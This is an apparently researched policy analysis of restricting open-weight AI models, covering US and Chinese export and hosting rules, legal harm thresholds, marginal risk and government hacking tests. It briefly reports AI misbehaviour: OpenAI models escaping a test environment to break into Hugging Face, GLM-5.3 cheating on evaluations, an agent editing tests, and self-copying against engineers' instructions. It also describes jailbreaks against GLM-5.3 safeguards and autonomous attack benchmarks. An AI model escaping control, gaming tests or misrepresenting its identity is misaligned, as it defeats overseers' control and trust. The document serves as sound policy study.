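American industry mostly opposed restrictions. On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. Anthropic did not, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that the companies' positions tend to reflect how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when people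 have more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones.

By then Kratsios was publicly defending open models. Notebookcheck stressed that, despite the headlines, the government had issued no order, regulation or ban. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. After that, no American decision could take K3 away from people who had downloaded it.

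By early December the administration had issued the DHS order, which covers DeepSeek, and the November chip rule, but it does not appear to have barred private companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In late November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on the methods Chinese developers use to build their models. McGuire predicted in the summer that within a year the United States would ban Chinese models or stop American clouds from serving them.

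An Entity List entry requires American firms to get a licence before they supply the listed company with certain goods, software or technology. It does not forbid them to download something the company has given away, although news reports often described it as a way to cut off American access to K3. The Commerce Department had already listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, when Hugging Face was running Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware in July 2026. Treasury sanctions would go further because they can forbid almost all dealings with a company, but a person who gets a free file from a third party might not be dealing with the file's developer.

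Congress has considered a milder approach, a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill had advanced by early September but was not yet law. Publicity can reach home users without anyone policing them. It will probably not persuade many companies unless the American models are good enough, and in July they were behind Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model.

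### Would a ban on company use work?

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. McGuire proposes leaving downloads unrestricted and instead forbidding businesses to enter into transactions involving Chinese models. The government would use ICTS rules, as it has done with Chinese cars.

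This part of a ban could probably work. A bank that builds its customer service on K3 has engineers who know which model it uses, invoices for the servers, and auditors who can ask about both. A disgruntled employee can also report the bank. Saving money on a cheaper model is hardly worth risking a federal investigation, so most large companies would comply without an inspection.

Enforcement would be weaker against renamed models and small firms. A software supplier might fine-tune K3, rename it and sell it to the bank, which might never learn where it came from. According to McGuire, K3 often responds that it is Anthropic's Claude, so an inspector couldn't rely on the model's answers to identify it. A five-person firm running a small Chinese model in its office would be nearly as hard to catch as a private person.

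The main objection to a ban on company use is that criminals rarely run legitimate businesses, so the ban would stop a bank from using K3 but not a gang that uses it to write ransomware. The gang is already breaking the law, and it has no auditors to check whether it complies.

The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of the ban. McGuire worries that Chinese models will write flawed or sabotaged code for American businesses. If that is the concern, legitimate companies are the right target, because they are the potential victims. As some evidence for it, Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. But if the ban is meant to stop people from using K3 to attack others, the objection is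 close to decisive.

A ban can also hurt defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards interfered because the work involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Under McGuire's proposal, it would have needed another model or an exemption.

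Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars. MacCarthy would instead allow any Chinese model that passed mandatory safety tests into the American market. His proposal at least ties the restriction to what a model does, though individuals could still download a model that failed.

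### Exports from the United States and China

An American export control on open weights would work much like a publication ban, because foreigners can use the same download page as everyone else. A separate article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse within the United States. Closed models are easier to control. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models, Anthropic could switch them off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

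China is better placed to control K3's successors, because Moonshot has to obey Chinese law. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and AI agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

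The exemption protects R1 and K3, whose weights anyone can already download. Moonshot's unreleased models are different because their weights are not yet public. The draft would give open-source exports simplified licensing, which suggests some new releases would need a licence. If so, Chinese officials could delay or refuse a release before the first foreign download, which American officials could not do with K3.

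Chinese exporters would have to comply, and officials could detect an unlicensed release as soon as it appeared on Hugging Face, though they could not recall it. The draft was not in force in December 2026. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft broadly fits what Cheung and Wang predicted in August, that Beijing would let developers release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

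### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Another argument against restriction is that it would make AI use harder to observe. If a ban stops American clouds from offering a capable model, some people who want it will run it on their own machines or rent it from a less careful host abroad. Nobody would then be monitoring those users, and officials might know less about misuse than they did before the ban. Truth on the Market supports one step of this argument, saying that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

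Two events in 2026 fit the prediction. Lawfare reported that after the June order on Anthropic's models, the defence contractor Palantir advised its customers to adopt open-weight models to "control their fate", and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. A month later, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 on a private machine after first trying the monitored services.

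This is fairly weak evidence. Palantir's advice was partly marketing and doesn't show how many customers followed it. Hugging Face moved because of a supplier's safeguards rather than a legal ban. Both cases involve lawful users of closed models, but the argument is mostly about people who would misuse an open-weight model on a monitored cloud.

Some of those people would never have used a monitored cloud, since a careful criminal can run the model privately from the start. The information lost under a hosting ban is about careless and opportunistic offenders, who use whatever service is convenient.

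The effect of a hosting ban also depends on the model's size. Someone who loses hosted access to K3 can't run it on a laptop, so they have to find a foreign host, buy expensive hardware or settle for a weaker model. A hosting ban would therefore probably reduce use of K3 as well as hide some of it. If a model runs on a laptop, most determined users would download it. The argument is therefore strongest against hosting bans on small models, and weak against a publication ban imposed before release, when users have no weights to take elsewhere.

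Researchers could measure the effect of a ban by comparing downloads and hosted use before and after it. The DHS order on DeepSeek is a poor test because civil servants are unlikely to secretly keep using a banned chatbot.

### One model under three bans

Suppose an American company develops Larch-2, the imaginary model from the Montana example, and the model runs on a good desktop computer. In the first case, the government bans publication before the company uploads the weights. In the second and third cases, the company publishes the weights in March and a ban takes effect in June. The second case bans hosting the model, and the third bans companies from using it.

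| Person or organisation | Publication ban before release | Hosting ban in June | Company-use ban in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the weights and can sell access to the model | Has the weights but cannot offer downloads or hosted access | Has the weights but cannot use them in its business |
| An American model library | Never receives the weights | Must remove them | Can still offer downloads to individuals |
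| A hospital that wants to self-host | Does not have the weights | Keeps its March copy and can use it | Has the file but must stop using it |
| The vet in Bozeman | Does not have the weights | Keeps her March copy and can use it | Can use it at home but not for her practice |
| A criminal who downloaded it in March | Does not have the weights | Still has them | Still has them |
| A criminal who wants it in July | Has to steal the weights | Finds a copy abroad or gets one from a friend | Downloads it from the library |

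Only the publication ban keeps Larch-2 from both criminals, but it also keeps the weights from the hospital and the vet. If the government banned publication only in June, people who had downloaded Larch-2 in March would keep their copies, and the ban would mostly affect the developer's next model. The government would therefore have to decide before release, when nobody outside the company had used the model and the evidence about its dangers came mainly from tests.

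## Which harms justify a restriction

A government that blocks a release has to act on a prediction of harm. American legislators have tried to limit these predictions by specifying which dangers count and how large and how likely the harm must be. They largely agree on size but disagree on likelihood, and the disagreement is more important because it can decide whether officials may stop the more dangerous of two models.

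California's SB 53 is the only American law in force that sets such a standard. New York's RAISE Act, which also sets one, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use the standard to determine what developers must assess and report, but neither lets officials block a model. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials do so, as would a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026.

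### The dangers that laws name

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a model that does any of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

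New York's legislators adopted the same list, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

The cyberattack clause has a gap that matters for self-hosting. If a ransomware gang runs an open-weight model on its own machine, asks it for malicious code and launches the attack itself, the clause does not seem to apply, because a human has directed the whole operation. Yet *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) warns about this kind of help, listing personalised phishing messages, faster malware writing and help with finding software flaws.

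The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause. Help with building a cyber weapon would count even if a person launched it, as long as the help is "not publicly available".

De Gregorio would restrict only particular abilities of a model, such as consistently producing working attacks on critical software. But published weights contain all of a model's abilities in one file, and he concedes that separating out the sensitive ones is technically hard.

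Loss of control also means something different for an open-weight model. Its developer gave up control at publication, so there is little left for the model to evade. The clause would mostly apply to a model that evades the control of a "user", for example if a model on a hospital's servers copied itself to an outside machine against the engineers' instructions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a much wider definition, covering any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An AI agent that cheats on a programming task by editing the test arguably qualifies.

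Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. It also omits AI that speeds up AI development, which Anthropic's June framework included as a fourth danger, as Quartz (2026) reported. The draft addresses that danger elsewhere, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

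The EU's AI Act uses a broader standard, "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of casualties. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific, and adds harmful manipulation of people to the dangers on the American lists.

### How large the harm must be

Most of the American texts require that the harm kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports the same thresholds for that draft.

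| Text | Status in December 2026 | Size of harm | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Safety plans and reports |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same | "Foreseeable and material" | Safety plans and reports |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Same | "Foreseeable" | Safety plans and audits |
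| FRONTIER Act | Bill; not law | Same | "Foreseeable and material" for plans and audits; also "imminent" for suspension | Plans, audits and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated October 2026; not law | Same | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | Court order blocking a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill; not law | At least 10 deaths or $100 million; no minimum for loss of control | Must already have happened | Order to restrict or shut down |
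| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | Ban on release |

The casualty figure has fallen from 100 to 50. SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 100. The figure of 50 looks more like a convention than a calculated threshold.

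SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a self-hosted model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms over a year. The total is $2 billion, but each theft is a separate incident and far too small to count. A computer worm that did the same damage overnight would qualify. Legislators who want to cover AI-assisted crime would need to let related incidents be counted together, since a criminal business usually takes modest sums from many victims.

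The AI Kill Switch Act is less strict than its lower figures may make it seem, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. Officials who foresaw 10,000 deaths would have to wait unless the model had already done something else on the list, such as resisting a shutdown.

### How likely the harm must be

None of these texts gives a probability. "Foreseeable" normally means that a sensible person could have anticipated the harm, and "material" excludes trivial risks. Together they set a fairly low threshold, which is reasonable when the law requires a safety plan or a report. In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "imminent" appears only in the reporting rules. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

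The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from intervention more sharply. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four triggers for a reportable incident require no harm. To suspend a model, however, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk".

SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that posed an "unreasonable" risk, a term from the law of negligence. A court would probably have weighed the risk in roughly the way the American judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case. He wrote that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under this formula, a very unlikely disaster can justify an expensive precaution if the disaster is large enough.

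SB 1047 also required developers to take "reasonable care". De Gregorio objects that such duties fall hardest on open-weight developers, who cannot see or control what users do with a model. That description is accurate, but it is less clear that the burden is unfair, because these developers chose to give up that control.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed by March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The amended Act does not include the ban.

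Anthropic's position also changed. Its June framework would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft requires the risk to be imminent and directs the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim cites an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

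Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. The specific commitment Hashim describes concerns the override of state laws, so the imminence test may remain.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that uses "severe risk" to trigger evaluations and liability but does not define the term. Without a definition, a developer could not tell which models the framework covered.

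### Why a test of imminence can pick the wrong model

Suppose a government is considering two models. Model A could help a skilled group make a dangerous virus, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use it to kill 10,000 people. Model B is good at breaking into hospital systems. A gang is already preparing an attack with it, and there is a 60% chance that the attack will kill 60 people this month.

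The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die:

- Model A: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year
- Model B: 0.60 × 60 = 36 deaths

Model A is almost three times as dangerous by this measure. But B's attack is likely, close and just large enough to pass the threshold of 50, so a judge could easily call it imminent. Nobody can name the attacker or date of A's attack, and it probably won't happen in any given year. If "imminent" means that the harm is about to occur, the judge blocks B and allows A.

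The FRONTIER Act may avoid this result, depending on how courts read it. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the deaths may be years away. Model A carries a 1% risk today, so the Secretary could suspend it if 1% is material. But on that reading "imminent" adds almost nothing to the definition of catastrophic risk, and judges usually assume that legislators meant each word to have some effect. The sponsors could clarify the meaning with one sentence in the updated text they have promised.

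The problem is worse if A is an open-weight model. A company can switch off a hosted model on the day it learns of a plot. If A's weights are public, the 1% chance recurs every year, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. By the time an attack counts as imminent, copies of the weights are on private disks and an order to the developer achieves very little.

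There is still a good argument for requiring imminence. The 60% estimate for B could rest on intercepted messages and a test of the gang's tools, but the 1% for A is closer to a guess. If the true figure is 0.01%, A's expected toll is one death a year and B is much worse. If officials could act on expected deaths alone, they could justify banning almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths.

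Anthropic has some reason to fear loose standards. Bot Mutiny cites a Politico report that the administration imposed the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models after a rush of phone calls with company executives.

A better test for publishing weights would justify a restriction at a lower likelihood of harm when the possible harm is greater, but would require real evidence for both the likelihood and the size of the harm. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar test. Independent evaluators would assess whether the largest developers have reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them, given the probability and size of each. Model A would fail unless its benefits were worth more than 100 lives a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the initial weighing to developers, who profit from a release.

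### Marginal risk

So far the example has treated all of A's danger as the result of releasing A. Some of it would exist anyway, because a determined group could use textbooks, search engines or other models. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = (chance of harm with the release) − (chance of harm without it)

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea of added risk into the debate on open weights. Its framework has researchers identify a specific threat, measure existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add, and consider how easily people could defend against that added risk. The paper applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most had not measured the added risk well enough to support a conclusion.

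The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, applied the approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, comparing open weights with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

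The result depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what one assumes would exist without the release. Suppose that publishing Larch-2, the imaginary open-weight model, would put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people at 1.5%.

| What people could use without Larch-2 | Chance without the release | Marginal risk | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, papers and web search | 0.5% | 1.0 percentage point | 100 |
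| The same, plus closed models with safeguards | 0.8% | 0.7 points | 70 |
| The same, plus a similar open-weight model | 1.4% | 0.1 points | 10 |

An opponent of the release will prefer the top row and the developer will prefer the bottom one. The right baseline for predicting what blocking Larch-2 would achieve is whatever people can actually get, now and in the future. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, blocking Larch-2 lowers the risk for only six months.

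SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act contain a small version of this test. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models include all the large general-purpose models, so a developer can cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that the information was already public. This puts the legal baseline close to the table's top row.

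The FRONTIER Act is less consistent because its weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". The developer of Larch-2 could argue that free advice from another open-weight model is publicly available.

The idea of marginal risk also helps in judging alarming demonstrations. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer shows that the safeguards were gone, but scientists had already published a synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. To establish a marginal risk, Yoon would need to show that the answer was correct and that it helped people who could not have followed the published work.

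### The objection about small steps

Critics of judging releases by marginal risk worry that every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing. Suppose the chance of the epidemic starts at 0.5% a year, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.3 percentage points. Eight developers each publish a model that adds 0.2 points. All eight pass, raising the chance to 2.1% a year and expected deaths from 50 a year to 210.

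One reply is to freeze the baseline, such as at the risk before any of these models came out. The exclusion in SB 53 works partly this way. But then the ninth developer is held responsible for the risk added by the first eight. Its model would raise the chance from 2.1% to 2.3%. At 2.3%, expected deaths are 180 above the frozen baseline, but blocking the ninth model would prevent only 20 of them.

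Defenders of marginal risk can also deny that the steps simply add up. If eight models give the same advice, the later ones may add almost nothing. Defences such as DNA order screening, vaccines and software repairs can also improve, which lowers the risk from every model at once. Both points are plausible, but neither is guaranteed. Models usually become more capable over time, so a ninth may offer help that the first eight could not.

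The objection shows that a regulator should also track total risk, but it does not refute marginal risk as a way to judge what a single decision would change. If the total is rising, the regulator can tighten the limit for each release or spend more on defences. A cap on the total would have to take effect while individual releases still looked harmless, and developers would object to that.

### Why privacy, copyright and bias are usually left out

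American draft laws that restrict models on safety grounds mostly leave privacy, copyright and discrimination to other laws. These harms aren't minor, but as with fraud, a court can usually punish the offender or compensate the victim afterwards. Neither would be an adequate remedy for an epidemic.

These harms also depend more on what someone does with a model than on who has the weights. A landlord who uses a self-hosted model to reject tenants because of their race breaks housing law, as he would with any other model. Taking the weights away from everyone else would do little for the tenants. Copyright is somewhat different, because the alleged wrong may occur during training, but the copyright holder can sue the developer whether or not it publishes the weights.

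Drafters of AI legislation have tried to keep other laws in force. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to apply privacy, civil rights and consumer law to people who use AI. The RAISE Act's duties add to those in other laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise argues that states should keep control of subjects outside a federal law's safety functions, such as child safety and consumer protection.

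Some legislators want a wider list of harms. A 2025 federal bill, which has not become law, included serious erosion of civil liberties and competition among the harms it covered, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The European definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights.

General law is weakest against anonymous offenders, such as someone who uses a self-hosted image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate and posts them under a false name. Congress responded to that problem by targeting the people who publish such images and the websites that host them, and did not restrict the models.

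## What tests show about the dangers of open-weight models

By December 2026, testers had good evidence that the best open-weight models could carry out some cyberattacks and that the models' safeguards did little to prevent this. The evidence about biological weapons was much weaker, and none of the main tests was designed to measure how much harm a release had caused.

Most of the results come from two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

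### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this comparison on 3 December using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

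Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its own index of capabilities and found an average gap of four months from January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks (standard tests), some public and some private. For each benchmark, it measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open model did the same. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because the questions in public benchmarks are online and can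 end up in a model's training data, and because developers can keep adjusting a model until its score rises.

CAISI saw the same pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks CAISI had picked before seeing any results. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of school competition mathematics. On PortBench, a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

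Private tests may exaggerate the gap a little. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

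*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of success (odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1), so a few months can make a big practical difference.

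AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
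|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
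| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All of these estimates are under a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues noted, so it has probably shrunk since then. The trend since 2025 is less clear, because AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI found that the general gap was widening slightly.

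The gap is most useful to legislators as a warning period. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in a test, an open-weight model will probably have it within a year, which gives the government time to prepare. But the estimates only measure how long ago closed models reached the abilities that open models have now, and a large jump in closed models could take more or less time to copy. The companies also have unreleased models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

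### Government tests of hacking ability

The early results were fairly reassuring. In September 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that "American AI dominates". That winter CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the exercises in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's R1 had solved 16.7%.

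Lutnick's comment is a reason for some caution about CAISI's results, since the department that runs CAISI also promotes American AI. But the British results support the same conclusion, and by mid-2026 both institutes were reporting much stronger open models.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for specialists with ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

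In a longer test, "The Last Ones", a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published joint results for Kimi K3 in July. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

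One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. However, a real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also designed the network with a route to the attacker's final goal. They concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone had told it to and given it initial access.

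The joint assessment also tested models on real software with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

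That was in July. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Developers and governments may run the benchmark differently, so the 24% and 54.4% scores may not be exactly comparable. Still, this is a very large improvement for two months. In its own September assessment, CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities.

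The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and saw it succeed at multistage attacks. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also broke instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating makes a score harder to interpret, because a tester who checks only the final answer may credit a model with a skill it did not use.

### How well the safeguards hold

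CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether the model would refuse dangerous work. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack but state no such purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

This is partly a hard problem of judgement, because security staff also build test attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious, and their technical requests can look the same as an attacker's. A company that hosts a model can check who the customer is and what else they have asked for, while a refusal trained into a model's weights can be based only on the conversation.

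GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. The result therefore shows a weakness in the safeguards, but not whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers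 work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison needs some independent support. The government tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 support the general conclusion, though not the exact percentages.

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, but none of these testers did so before testing. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A high refusal rate gives some protection against careless or impulsive users, but very little against determined ones.

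That person doesn't need to do the fine-tuning, either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are based on gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI published in August 2025.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the research by an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches much the same view. It describes safeguards on open-weight models as easier to remove and misuse as harder to trace. It reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Because open-weight models trail closed ones by months, one with similar abilities is likely to follow within a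 year, with the same doubt about biological weapons but without the developer monitoring its use.

### Measuring what a release adds

A gap in months does not measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. When CAISI and AISI compared K3 with American models, they used versions of the American models with the companies' monitoring and filters turned off. This is the right way to find out whose models are stronger, but a ransomware gang cannot get those versions. In July, the gang's realistic alternative to K3 was GLM-5.2, the best model it could already download.

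K3 led GLM-5.2 by eight percentage points on ExploitBench and by six steps on the simulated network. These figures are the closest the government tests come to measuring a marginal effect, but they show only differences in ability. Estimating the added risk would also require knowing how many criminals would use the better model and how many more of their attacks would succeed.

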